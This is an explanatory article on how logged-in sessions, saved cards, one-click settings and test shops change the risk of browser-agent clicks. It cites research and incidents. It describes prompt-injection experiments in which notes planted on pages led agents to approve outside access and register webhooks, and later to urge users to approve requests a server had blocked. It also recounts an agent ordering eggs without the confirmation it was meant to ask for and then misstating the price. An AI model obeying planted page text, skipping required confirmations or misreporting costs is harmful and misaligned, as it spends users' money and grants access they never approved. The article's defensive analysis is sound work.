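# How logged-in sessions, saved payment methods and account settings change the risk of an AI agent's actions

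## Why the same click can have different consequences

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms to carry out a user's task. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that these products run. Software gives the model a description of the current page, the model returns an action, and the software performs it in the browser, repeating these steps until the task ends. The model works from what the page shows, but the effect of a click also depends on facts the page may not show, such as who is signed in, whether the shop has a saved card, or whether the site is live or a test copy.

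Take a button with the words "Buy now", and an agent that presses it once in each of four accounts.

- A guest has not signed in, and the shop holds no card. The click leads to a form that asks for one, and nothing more happens until somebody fills it in. The plain "Buy it now" button in Shopify's *Accelerated checkout buttons*, a help page for shop owners, works much like this: it skips the cart and opens the checkout.
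- A signed-in user has a card on file. The click opens a review page with the card, the address and the delivery speed, and the order waits for a second click. Amazon's *Buy Now Ordering* describes such a review step, either in a pop-up or on a checkout page.
- Another signed-in user has one-click ordering, a setting or button that places an order at once with a default card and address. The click charges the card. In the shop software that Adobe's *Magento_InstantPurchase module* documents, the next thing the customer sees is a confirmation message.
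- The last account belongs to a test shop, where developers try out their checkout. The order seems to go through and no money moves. Stripe's *Test your integration*, from the payments company, even supplies a card number that simulates a successful Visa charge.

### What makes the accounts differ

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser, which sends it back with later requests. Google's *What are cookies?* lists recognising users and keeping them logged in from page to page among the uses of cookies. This recognition lasts for a session, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as beginning when the user proves their identity and ending with a termination event. During the session, the browser presents a secret in place of the password, so an agent that takes over the browser partway through needs no password for most of what it does.

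A stored payment method is a card or wallet that a merchant, browser or payment service keeps so the customer doesn't have to enter it again. A role is a named set of permissions. Auth0, which sells login software, describes organisations assigning permissions by role, so an administrator can do things an ordinary member cannot. A test system is a copy of a service, cut off from the real customers and money that the live, or "production", system handles.

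Together these make up account state, meaning the facts about an account and its settings that determine what an action does. Hidden state is the part that the agent cannot see on the current screen.

Whether a fact is hidden depends on the page. A customer's name in the corner shows that somebody is signed in, but the default card may appear only on a settings page, such as Amazon's Your Purchase Preferences. Sometimes the button itself is a clue. Adobe's shop software displays its instant-purchase button only if the store has switched the feature on and the customer is logged in and has default addresses and a valid stored payment method. Shopify chooses between kinds of button partly by the visitor's browser, device and payment history, so two people looking at the same product can see different ones. An agent that knew these rules could infer something from the button if it also knew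 which software the shop runs.

### Risk belongs to the action and the state together

The outcome of a click depends on both the action and the current state. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts on a world it sees only in part. In that model, a function takes the current state and the chosen action and returns the next state. A screenshot is an observation of the state and may leave much of it out, so the agent chooses an action with incomplete knowledge of the state.

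So nobody can judge a button's risk from the button alone. Suppose an operator, the company or person who deploys the agent, lists the dangerous buttons. Including "Buy now" would stop the agent even when the shopper is a guest and the click would harmlessly lead to a card form, but leaving it out would let the agent charge a customer who has one-click purchasing turned on.

What one can calculate is an expected loss, which averages over the states the account might be in:

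Expected loss of action a = Σ P(s) × L(a, s), summed over all possible states s

Here P(s) is the probability that the account is in state s, and L(a, s) is the loss if the agent takes action a in that state. Suppose an agent presses "Buy now" for a $60 item that nobody asked for. The shop is live, and the agent cannot tell what kind of account it has. Put the chance of a guest account at 0.5, of a review page at 0.3 and of an immediate charge at 0.2, and count the full $60 as lost if the charge goes through. (These are invented figures, chosen to make the sum easy.)

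0.5 × $0 + 0.3 × $0 + 0.2 × $60 = $12

The $12 loss is an average, and no single account loses that amount. An operator whose agents made this mistake a thousand times would expect to lose $12,000, all of it through about 200 orders, while the other 800 clicks would cost nothing. This makes the error easy to underestimate from experience, because someone who watched the agent press the button five times in guest accounts would have seen nothing go wrong.

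The zero for the review page covers only one click. If the agent then presses "Place order" on the next page, that state also costs $60, and the expected loss rises to $30. A review page protects an account only if a person or the agent reviews the order there.

The losses also depend on what the user wanted. If the user had asked for the item, the immediate charge would complete the task, and the agent would get stuck at the guest's card form. Unrequested purchases do happen, as in the egg example in the discussion of saved cards. An agent that could learn the state before clicking would know whether the loss would be $0 or $60 instead of relying on an average, so checking first can be worth some trouble.

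An experiment on a related problem supports judging action and state together. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He et al., 2026) pairs 100 office workflows that end in a violation of company policy with harmless versions that end in the same action. For instance, sending a campaign draft to a marketing platform is routine unless an earlier step added internal pricing to the draft. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations. A checker that also reconstructed the state of the workflow caught 96%, and it passed 94% of the harmless versions.

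Cong and colleagues chose cases in which no single action revealed the violation, so a checker of single actions was bound to do badly, and the 9% should not be generalized to all offices. Two of their other results are more informative. A safeguard that read the record of earlier steps but did not work out what state those steps had produced still left 92% of the state-dependent violations in place, so access to the history was of little use without that extra step. The team also audited a marketing agent in use at an e-commerce company over four weeks. There, reconstructing the state raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points, which is a large gain, though smaller than on the constructed cases.

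One definition of an agent's "state" covers approvals, accumulated content and destinations, most of which result from the agent's earlier actions. But somebody may have saved a payment card years before the agent started, so the agent could not learn about it by reviewing its own steps.

### Modes and mode errors

Engineers met this problem long before browser agents, in machines where the same control could do different things. A mode is a condition of a system that determines how it interprets input. The interface designer Jef Raskin called an interface modal with respect to a gesture when the system's response to that gesture depends on its current state and the user is not attending to that state. By this definition, an interface is not modal for a user who has its state fully in mind, even if the same gesture can produce different responses.

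A mode error is an action that is right for one state of a system, taken while the system is in another. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 everyday errors and took the name from text editors that had separate modes for typing text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, a writer who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and lost the ability to undo the damage. In Norman's analysis, the writer misclassified the situation, though the intention was sound and the keys were the intended ones. An agent that presses the one-click button expecting a review page makes the same mistake. It presses the button it meant to press, so a test of click accuracy would count the action as correct.

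The gravest example is an airliner crash at Bangalore, discussed in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA. During the approach the pilot selected a lower altitude, which is an ordinary thing to do. But the aircraft had come within 200 feet of the altitude previously entered, and the automation had already switched to a mode for capturing that altitude. In that mode, selecting a lower altitude also activated "open descent" mode, which set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. To hold its speed without power, the aircraft descended too fast, and it struck the ground short of the runway. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the earlier target and did not expect the mode to change, and so may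 not have watched the indicators closely.

A shop's one-click setting works the same way, with far less at stake. Saving a card changes what the customer's next click will do.

The comparison is imperfect because the cockpit displayed its modes and the pilot missed them. A web page may not show the hidden state at all. Closer attention to the screen would help an agent that overlooked a notice reading "1-Click is on", but not an agent on a page with no such notice.

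Even what the screen shows can go out of date. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents that work through a graphical interface choose each action from observations made before or at the start of a reasoning step, and do not revise the decision if the interface changes while they compute. If a session expires or another person changes a setting during that time, the agent acts on outdated information.

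### How an agent's position differs from a person's

The owner of an account usually set it up. They may remember entering the card, and perhaps turning on one-click ordering, even when the screen shows neither. An agent typically has no such memory, unless someone has told it about the settings or it has kept notes from an earlier visit. But it still gets the power those settings provide. *TClone* (2026) observes that a computer-use agent often inherits the privileges of the user or machine it controls, along with any cookies and keys there.

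Agents differ in how much they inherit from the user's browser. Ukani and colleagues report that some run in the user's main browser or browser profile. The version of Browser Use that they tested opens the user's installed copy of Chrome with a separate profile, so saved passwords and browsing history do not load. ChatGPT Agent works in a browser on a remote server. For the same user and the same shopping task, one agent could reach the shop as a signed-in customer and another as a guest.

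People can misjudge what their own settings will do, so their advantage over an AI agent is easy to exaggerate. In 2017 the British consumer site MoneySavingExpert advised Amazon customers who had paid more for delivery than they intended when placing one-click orders from their own accounts. They could not make free delivery the default for these orders. Professionals under pressure also lose track of settings. When Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through an aborted takeoff in a simulator, 65% were not aware that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Some could describe the settings correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

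People sometimes avoid mistakes because they remember their account settings. An agent starts without that knowledge, and the owner who could supply it may have delegated the task to avoid thinking about settings.

### Two other problems that look like hidden state

A misleading label gives the agent a wrong idea of what a click will do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes a test page where a user who wants to cancel a subscription must choose "Yes, I am cold-blooded". That wording would pressure every visitor, whatever their account contained, and a clearer label would fix the problem. But hidden state can cause harm even when the label is accurate, as "Buy now" is in all four accounts above.

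Buttons with the same label can do different things in different shops. According to Adobe's *Configure Instant Purchase*, merchants can put any text on the button that places an order immediately, and the default is "Instant Purchase". At the bookseller Barnes & Noble, a button with the same label opens the checkout page, where the customer still has to submit the order, according to *About Instant Purchase*. An agent that learned what the label means at Barnes & Noble would wrongly expect a checkout page in a shop that kept Adobe's default.

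Some actions, by contrast, are hard to undo in every state. An email to a customer can't be taken back once it is sent, whoever was signed in. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats reversibility as a separate property when comparing agents that work through a screen with agents that type commands, and judges the commands far more consequential and irreversible. The loss L(a, s) from mistakenly taking a hard-to-undo action is high for every state s, so learning the state would hardly change the decision, and the operator can mark the action as dangerous in advance. Hidden state matters most when the same action would cause no loss in one account and a serious loss in another that looks the same on the screen.

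## What a signed-in session lets an agent do

Most account state has no effect until sign-in connects the browser with an account. A shop needs the session to identify whose saved card to charge, and a forum needs it to put a name on a comment.

### From a password to an accepted click

When a user signs in, the server usually generates a secret random value, called a session identifier, that replaces the password during the session. The browser keeps it in a cookie. When a later request arrives with that cookie, the server uses the identifier to find the matching account and carries out the request as if it came from the account's owner.

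MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, uses a bank transfer as its example. The user submits a form with a recipient and an amount, the browser sends the form with the cookie, and the server validates the cookie and makes the transfer. The cookie check establishes only that the request came from a browser where the user had signed in, not who filled in the form or whether the user wanted the transfer.

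A signed-in session can last a long time. The IETF's *Cookies* (2026), a draft standard from the body that maintains many of the internet's protocols, suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier. Someone who signs in to an account and hands the browser to an agent eleven days later may also be giving the agent access to that account, even if they have forgotten signing in.

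The site's records also don't show whether the person or the agent acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in, told NIST that when an agent uses a person's credentials, its actions look the same as the person's in every audit log. The foundation was describing companies whose staff share passwords, keys and session cookies with agents. Its earlier white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), describes an alternative in which the agent presents a token that identifies both the user who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. With an ordinary session cookie, the server can identify only the user.

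A site could still guess from behaviour whether an agent is acting. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven browser agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post to a forum on a test site that recorded how they did it. The browser's technical characteristics helped little where several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement were much more useful. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. A classifier trained on the recordings detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one. A site that collected this kind of data could therefore often tell that an agent was clicking, but not whether the user had asked for the click. Detection may also become harder if agents learn to move the mouse more like people.

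### What the session adds to a click

The same four buttons do very different things with and without a session:

| Button | Nobody signed in | User signed in |
|---|---|---|
| "Post comment" | The site asks the visitor to sign in | The comment appears under the user's name |
| "Send" in a mail account | The visitor never reaches the mailbox | The message leaves from the user's address |
| "Save" on a settings page | The visitor never reaches the page | The new setting applies to later visits as well |
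| "Approve access" | The site asks the visitor to sign in | Another company's program can use the account |

An access approval can do harm long after the agent has stopped. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) calls an action authorization-bearing if completing it changes who has access to the user's resources. Access granted this way outlasts the agent's session, so signing the agent out doesn't remove it. The user has to find the approval and revoke it, which is hard if they don't know it exists.

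Restoring the computer doesn't undo these actions either. *TClone* describes a system that can return a whole desktop to an earlier version after an agent's mistake, but it does not reverse emails or online payments, because their effects are on somebody else's servers.

Some agents also get permissions that the user granted through the browser rather than the site. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that run as browser extensions and can use the camera and microphone on any site where the user has already allowed it. If the user once let a video-meeting site use the camera, such an agent can join a meeting there with the camera on. An agent with its own browser starts without these permissions or any sign-ins, though the paper notes that some remote agents, including OpenAI's Operator, may keep a sign-in for later use.

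### What still interrupts the agent

Sessions expire, so a click that published a comment yesterday may lead to a sign-in page today, and an agent without the password has to stop there. This protects the account only by chance, because it depends on when the user last signed in, which the screen rarely shows.

A site can also require the password again before a sensitive change. The IETF draft describes one way to do this with two cookies, one for reading and one for making changes. The browser withholds the second cookie from requests that start on a different site, and the server then requires the user to sign in again before it changes anything. But if the agent clicks a button on the site's own page, the browser sends both cookies and no password request appears. To stop the agent, the site would have to require the password for the action itself, regardless of which cookies it receives.

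Sites differ in which actions require the user to enter their password again, and an agent often can't tell beforehand which click will trigger the prompt. An agent that expects a password prompt before every serious action will make a mistake on the first site that doesn't have one.

### Ambient authority

Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for power that works like a session cookie. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone entitled to enter. Someone who leaned on the wrong door would end up in the room, whereas if the doors had keys, they would first have to pick out a key.

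A browser agent in a signed-in session acts with ambient authority. When it clicks "Save", the browser adds the cookie automatically, so the agent acts as the account owner without choosing to. It can't specify that a click should go through only if it works without signing in. The IETF draft describes cookies as a form of ambient authority because the web address identifies what to act on, while the cookie separately supplies the permission.

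Signed-in sessions do not always fit the idea of ambient authority exactly. An agent can sometimes choose a browser profile or sign out, but that choice applies to everything it does afterwards, not to a single click. When a site asks for the password again, someone has to supply a credential for that specific action, so the authority for that action is no longer ambient.

### The confused deputy

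Ambient authority becomes more dangerous when somebody other than its owner picks the target. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The staff let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing information. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the user did not, so it overwrote the billing information.

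Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permission for the user's files and its own permission for the statistics, but no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

A browser agent is a confused deputy when the user supplies the session and a page supplies the target. Suppose a user asks an agent to finish the setup steps in a guide, and the guide gives an address where the account's reports should go. The agent enters that address with the user's authority, although the user has never seen it. The guide's author needn't be malicious, since an outdated address would also send the reports to the wrong place.

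But many of an agent's mistakes are simpler and involve no third party. For example, an agent asked to delete an old draft might delete the wrong one by mistake, which it can do because the user is signed in.

Unlike Hardy's compiler, which couldn't compare the file name with anybody's intentions, an agent's language model can read both the task and the page and may detect a conflict between them. Tests can measure how reliably it does so.

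### Why defences against forged requests don't help

Websites have dealt with one version of the confused deputy for years. In a forged request, a malicious page contains a hidden form addressed to, say, the user's bank. When the user opens the page, a script submits the form, the browser may attach the bank's cookie, and the bank sees what looks like a normal transfer. MDN describes several defences:

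- The bank puts an unpredictable value, a token, into its own form and rejects any submission without it. The malicious page can't guess the value.
- The browser adds a header to each request that tells the bank whether the request came from the bank's own site or a different one.
- The bank marks its cookie so that the browser leaves it out of some or all requests from other sites.

These defences distinguish requests made from the bank's own pages from requests made by other sites. A browser agent opens the bank's real page and presses the real button, so the token is in the form, the header reports the bank's own site, and the browser sends the cookie. Hossen makes the same point about access approvals, where binding a request to the real form does not distinguish the agent's request from the user's. Another site may have prompted the request through a page the agent read, but none of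 these defences checks what the agent reads.

### An experiment with access approvals

In June 2026, Hossen measured how often this happens by running the open-source Browser Use software with two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on websites hosted on a local machine.

In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. A short note planted on the page presented an outside program's request for access to the user's workspace as an unfinished step. It linked to an approval page on another site, which had a single button. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any setup tasks that a guide listed as pending, and a planted note contained a request for a webhook, a web address to which the service would automatically send the account's billing events. The user had not named any address.

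Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs, approving access in 53 and registering a webhook in 20. They approved access even though the page displayed an access code containing the word "privileged" in all 53 of those runs. In ten of them, the page also displayed a request to review the details before approving.

When a harmless note replaced the planted one, no agent sent a request in 92 runs, so the planted notes seem to have caused the clicks. The comparison is weaker for the access approvals, because the harmless version also left out the link to the approval page. Twenty of the harmless webhook runs kept the link to the settings page, and the agents didn't use the form in those either.

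Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written policy saying that only the user's task, not text on a page, could authorise an approval. The model still approved access in 7 of 10 runs, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. On another version of the site, which labelled the different parties in the page code and used more standard wording on the approval page, the same policy cut approvals to 1 in 10. Because the versions differed in several ways, it is unclear which change helped. A company that tested the policy only on the labelled pages would have thought it much safer than it was.

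The last defence added a check to the service without changing the model. Before each run, the server received a list of what the user's task authorised, which was either a particular program and account or a particular webhook address. It refused any request that didn't match. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, making 103 attempts in total, and the server rejected every one. In another 73 runs, the user's task named the action, and the server allowed it every time.

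The 70 rejections were certain in advance, because the attack tasks authorised nothing, so the list was empty, and there was no other route to the action. They do show that agents keep trying, so such a check has to work on every attempt. It is harder to tell how well it would work outside the laboratory. In some runs a human had written the list, and in the others a simple program produced it by recognising two fixed forms of request. Real users phrase their tasks in many different ways, and each misreading would block something the user wanted or allow something they didn't. A real service would also need to know that an agent was controlling the session, and to receive the list through a channel that no web page could alter.

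The server blocked 53 access-approval runs, but in 49 of them the agent's final answer told the user to approve the request as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the access that the server had just refused.

The result of 73 out of 73 comes from two models, two scenarios and a plainly visible note, and a different mix would probably give a lower rate. On the labelled pages, an earlier OpenAI model approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and when Hossen used a less direct note in small print, it approved none in 10. Hossen's server also had no login, treated every request as coming from the user's session, and never asked anyone to sign in again. A real service that required a fresh password or an administrator's consent could have stopped some of these approvals. The result does show that these agents needed no authority beyond a valid session.

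### Acting as the wrong account

People often stay signed in to several accounts at once, such as a personal and a work account in the same browser, or use one login that covers several workspaces. The service accepts actions in any of them and applies each action to whichever account or workspace the page is using. An agent asked to post an announcement could therefore publish the right text from the wrong account without getting an error message. The page may identify the current account only by a name or a small picture in the corner, or not at all.

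One of Hossen's control conditions comes close to this situation. The task authorised access to Billing Workspace Archive, but the request on the page and its approval screen was for Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong workspace in 5 of 5 runs, and the service's check rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 submitted no approvals in 8 runs. It reported that the screen showed a different workspace from the task's and that it had not approved the request.

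The account name was on the screen in every run, so hidden state doesn't explain the smaller model's failure. GPT-5.5 succeeded because it could compare the name on the page with the task. Both workspaces in the test belonged to one user with one login, and the page encouraged the agent to use the wrong one, so the results don't measure how often an agent confuses two separate logins without that encouragement.

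When several sessions are open, an agent can also leak information from one account to another. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. An agent, however, can read both sites and retain what it has read. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browsers with built-in agents and found that data crossed between sites even without an attack. In one example, a page displays part of another site inside a frame. The user asks the agent to summarise the page in a text box, and the agent includes the framed content in its summary. This copies the framed site's data into the other site, although the user never asked for that. If the user is signed in to the framed site, the data could be private.

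### How much of its authority an agent uses

Most tasks need only a small part of what the agent could do. *TClone* measures this on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks in browsers, office programs and other applications. The unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) and over 100,000 files. Across a variety of tasks, the agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

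People doing the same tasks also used only a small part of the machine, so the surplus isn't specific to AI. These counts are also a poor guide to how much harm the unused part could do, because one call that deletes files can do more harm than a hundred that read the clock. The counts come from a computer rather than a web account, but the pattern is easy to recognise in web accounts too. An agent that only needs to read one message gets a mail session that can also send, delete and forward.

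How much an agent can do without anyone's agreement may matter more than how much it can do in total. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents against a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the project. With OpenAI's Codex, 597 of these were possible when the agent had to ask for approval, and all 599 were possible under its "Full Access" setting. But under the approval setting, Codex could bring about only 53% of the possible outcomes without the user's agreement, while with full access it could bring about all of them alone. In a signed-in browser, a request to re-enter the password can serve as that approval, but only on the sites and for the actions where somebody has chosen to require it.

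## Saved cards and one-click ordering

An agent in a signed-in session can use whatever the account holds, which in a shop often includes a way to pay. How easily the agent can trigger a charge depends on where the customer keeps the card and on a few settings that the customer may have chosen years earlier.

### Where people keep their cards

A shop can save a customer's card in their account. Crossmint, which sells checkout software for agents, documents how an agent buys inside a customer's signed-in session. The agent selects the saved card at checkout, so nobody has to submit one. It can also use the account's saved addresses and defaults. A card saved this way works only at that shop.

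A browser can also save the card and use it to fill in forms. The shop then has no saved card and its checkout shows an empty card form, but the browser can fill in the form as soon as the agent reaches it. This works on any site with a card form, including sites the customer has never visited.

A wallet or payment service, such as PayPal, stores the user's card and uses it to pay any shop that accepts the service. The agent starts the payment by clicking the service's button. The service may first require the user to sign in or approve the payment, but an open session can remove the need to sign in.

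| Where the card is | What stands between the agent and a charge | Where the card works |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere the agent can reach | Someone has to supply the card number and address, then the agent places the order | Any shop |
| The browser's autofill | The browser fills in the form, then the agent places the order | Any site with a card form |
| A wallet or payment service | The agent presses the wallet's button and gets past any approval the wallet requires | Shops that accept the wallet |
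| The shop's own account | The agent accepts a card and address, then places the order | That shop |

Some people now connect a credit card directly to the agent. Instinct, a personal assistant that works through text messages, lets users do this, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). The agent can then use the card across different shops, and signing out of a shop doesn't remove its access to the card.

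An account can also hold value that isn't on a card, such as frequent-flyer miles, which remain even if the traveller deletes every saved card. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. According to *AI Flight Bookings* (Grace L., 2026), one of the airline's concerns was that assistants could spend travellers' miles.

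### How settings remove the remaining steps

Take a shop that has a customer's card but no default settings. An agent that wants to buy something has to do five things:

1. Put the item in the cart.
2. Open the checkout.
3. Choose a delivery address.
4. Choose a card.
5. Press "Place order".

If the customer has set a default address and card, the agent doesn't have to choose either. The checkout page is already filled in and needs only the final click. One-click ordering skips the cart and checkout page, so a single click on the product page places the order.

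Every step is a chance for the agent, or a person watching it, to notice a mistake. Suppose that chance is q at each of n steps, and that noticing at one step has nothing to do with noticing at another. Then:

Probability that a mistaken order goes through = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each step has a 30% chance of catching a mistaken order (an invented figure), about 17% of mistaken orders get through five steps, and 70% get through one. The real difference is probably smaller, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may approve the same wrong order at every step.

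### Why an empty card form stops an agent

Shops ask for a card number to get paid, but when an agent doesn't know the number, the form also serves as an unintended check on whether the customer wants the goods. The agent has to ask the user for the number before any money moves, so the user learns that a payment is coming. In the formula, q is close to 1 at this step, so a single card form can stop more mistaken orders than several pages the agent can click through alone.

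A typed card number works like the key in Miller, Yee and Shapiro's comparison, because somebody has to choose to use it. With a stored card, the door opens automatically. The customer agreed once to store the card, perhaps to save typing on one order, and the shop relies on that decision for every later purchase on the account. The customer may not hear about a purchase until the bank sends an alert.

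Some shops charge a stored card without asking for a password or other confirmation. Others require a password, but entering it once may also cover later purchases, as it did in the US cases on children's in-app purchases.

The user can also remove the barrier by giving the agent the card number. In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that tried to shop with card numbers its customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Such a block is probably less effective when the card is already saved with the shop, because the customer has paid there before and the agent's charge may look like any other order.

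Even with a card number, an agent may fail to buy anything. De Boer reports in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* that the mathematician Hannah Fry gave an agent a real card and asked it for paperclips. The agent used up $100 trying but could not get past the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. CAPTCHAs are another barrier not built to check a customer's intentions, and an operator can't count on them, since a better agent may solve them and many shops don't show one.

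All these barriers also stop purchases that the user wants. Shops lose customers at the card form, so they have spent decades trying to get rid of it.

### Amazon's 1-Click

Amazon launched 1-Click ordering in 1997. According to Unal and Park's *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2021), the company obtained a US patent on the method in September 1999 and sued Barnes & Noble over a similar feature called Express Lane. Apple bought a licence a year later and eventually used 1-Click in iTunes, iPhoto and the App Store. One widely repeated estimate valued the patent at $2.4 billion a year, but Unal and Park call such estimates anecdotal because only Amazon knows what the feature earned.

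Amazon's one-click patent expired in September 2017. Magento began offering retailers its Instant Purchase button that December, and Shopify brought out its own version. In 2016, only a few companies charged customers immediately, so a rule such as "expect one-click ordering at Amazon and Apple" would have covered most of the risk in the United States. Now any shop may have the feature, so an agent has to check each one.

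### What shoppers did when the checkout disappeared

Unal and Park studied how one-click ordering changes what customers buy, working with an unnamed Asian retailer that sells shoes, clothes and other goods online and in physical shops. Amazon's patent applied only in the United States, so the retailer was free to copy one-click ordering, which it did on January 1, 2017.

Unal and Park took a random sample of 977 customers who registered for one-click ordering in the first nine months. The comparison group was 17,229 customers who had bought something online in 2016 and hadn't registered by August 2018. Customers chose whether to register, so the two groups differed from the start. To correct for this, Unal and Park matched registered customers with similar unregistered ones, using what the retailer knew about them beforehand. They then compared how each group's purchases changed.

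In the working paper, customers who registered spent 17.4% more over the following 12 months. The final version appeared in *Management Science*. Summarising it for Cornell University in *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study*, Lee (2023) reports that spending rose by 28.5% over 15 months, and that customers ordered 43% more often and bought 36% more items.

Both versions used a sample of 977 customers, yet the estimate grew by more than half between them, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Matching can use only what the retailer recorded, so somebody who registered because they were planning to buy a lot of clothes that year would look like somebody who bought more because of the button. Unal and Park also acknowledge that they studied only one retailer, and they call for studies of other companies and industries.

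Unal and Park found only limited evidence that one-click ordering led to impulse buying. The usual checkout may still prevent some unwanted purchases, since about 70% of online shoppers abandon their carts before paying and some of them presumably reconsider when they see the total. But Unal and Park attribute the extra purchases to easy ordering making the shop more attractive. In the published figures, customers visited the website 7% more often after registering, looked at 9.3% more pages and stayed 7.8% longer on each visit.

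The explanation that people visit a shop more often because they enjoy the checkout doesn't apply to agents, so the 28.5% figure doesn't predict how much more an agent would spend. The study does make it plausible that the number of steps affects how many orders people place. Testing whether the steps catch an agent's mistakes would require giving agents the same tasks in accounts with and without one-click ordering and counting the unwanted orders.

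### The $31 eggs

*Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database dates the best-documented unwanted purchase by a browser agent to February 7, 2025. The customer, newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler, described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He was trying out Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI then offered as a preview to subscribers of its $200 plan.

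Fowler asked an AI agent to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it an address. To search, the agent needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services. Fowler provided them without considering that they also let the agent use the credit cards saved with those services.

The agent first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told the agent it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead it moved to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the credit card app on Fowler's phone reported a purchase.

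The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the price on Mercato. A delivery fee of $7.99, service fees of $4, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. The agent had ordered through Fowler's Instacart account and paid with a card saved there.

As a safeguard, OpenAI's agent was supposed to ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, and OpenAI's examples included purchases, but the agent didn't ask before placing Fowler's order. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests Fowler's order wasn't the only one placed without confirmation. OpenAI also said it had begun tightening the confirmation requirements and improving how the agent detects ambiguous situations in which it should ask.

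The agent seems to have gone through a normal checkout rather than one-click ordering, since the order included a tip and a priority fee and Fowler's column mentions Instacart's checkout screen. The saved card still mattered, because without it the agent would probably have stopped to ask Fowler for his card details before placing the order. When OpenAI's Operator needed sensitive information such as a password, it paused and asked the user to take over the browser and type it in.

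The task also brought the agent close to placing an order. A delivery service may not show its full price until checkout, so an agent looking for the cheapest delivered eggs has good reason to fill a cart and go there. At that point, one more click buys the eggs. If the account had no saved card, an agent could go just as far to find the price without doing harm.

Asking Fowler to confirm the purchase might not have fully solved the problem, because the agent could have given the wrong price. It later reported the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

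### A fake shop and a card in the browser

Fowler's card was saved in an account at a real shop. A test by Guardio later in 2025 shows what can happen when the card is saved in the browser. Guardio sells security products to consumers, so it benefits if people find AI browsers alarming.

For Guardio's *Scamlexity*, Nati Tal and Shaked Chen used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. They opened it in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, and wrote "Buy me an Apple Watch". The page contained plenty of signs that it wasn't Walmart's, but the agent found the watch, put it in the cart and completed the checkout without asking for confirmation. It used an address and credit card from the browser's autofill.

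This happened in only some runs. In others, the agent refused because something seemed wrong, or asked the human to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way. The technology site iTnews also tried Comet and found that it would fill a cart but would not use payment details and personal information to check out (*AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*).

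The two accounts are compatible, since Guardio also saw refusals and a journalist who tried only a few times could easily have missed an occasional failure. Together they show that Comet could give card details to a fake shop in 2025, but not how often it did so, and agents have changed a great deal since.

Unlike Fowler, the user in this test had asked for a purchase, and might have quickly approved a request to confirm the order unless they looked closely at the shop. The test also shows that an agent can be unsafe even where the user has no account. A fake shop has no cards on file, but autofill can complete a payment form that would otherwise stop the agent. The guest in the opening example therefore loses $0 only if neither the browser nor the agent has access to a card.

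### Cases from 2026

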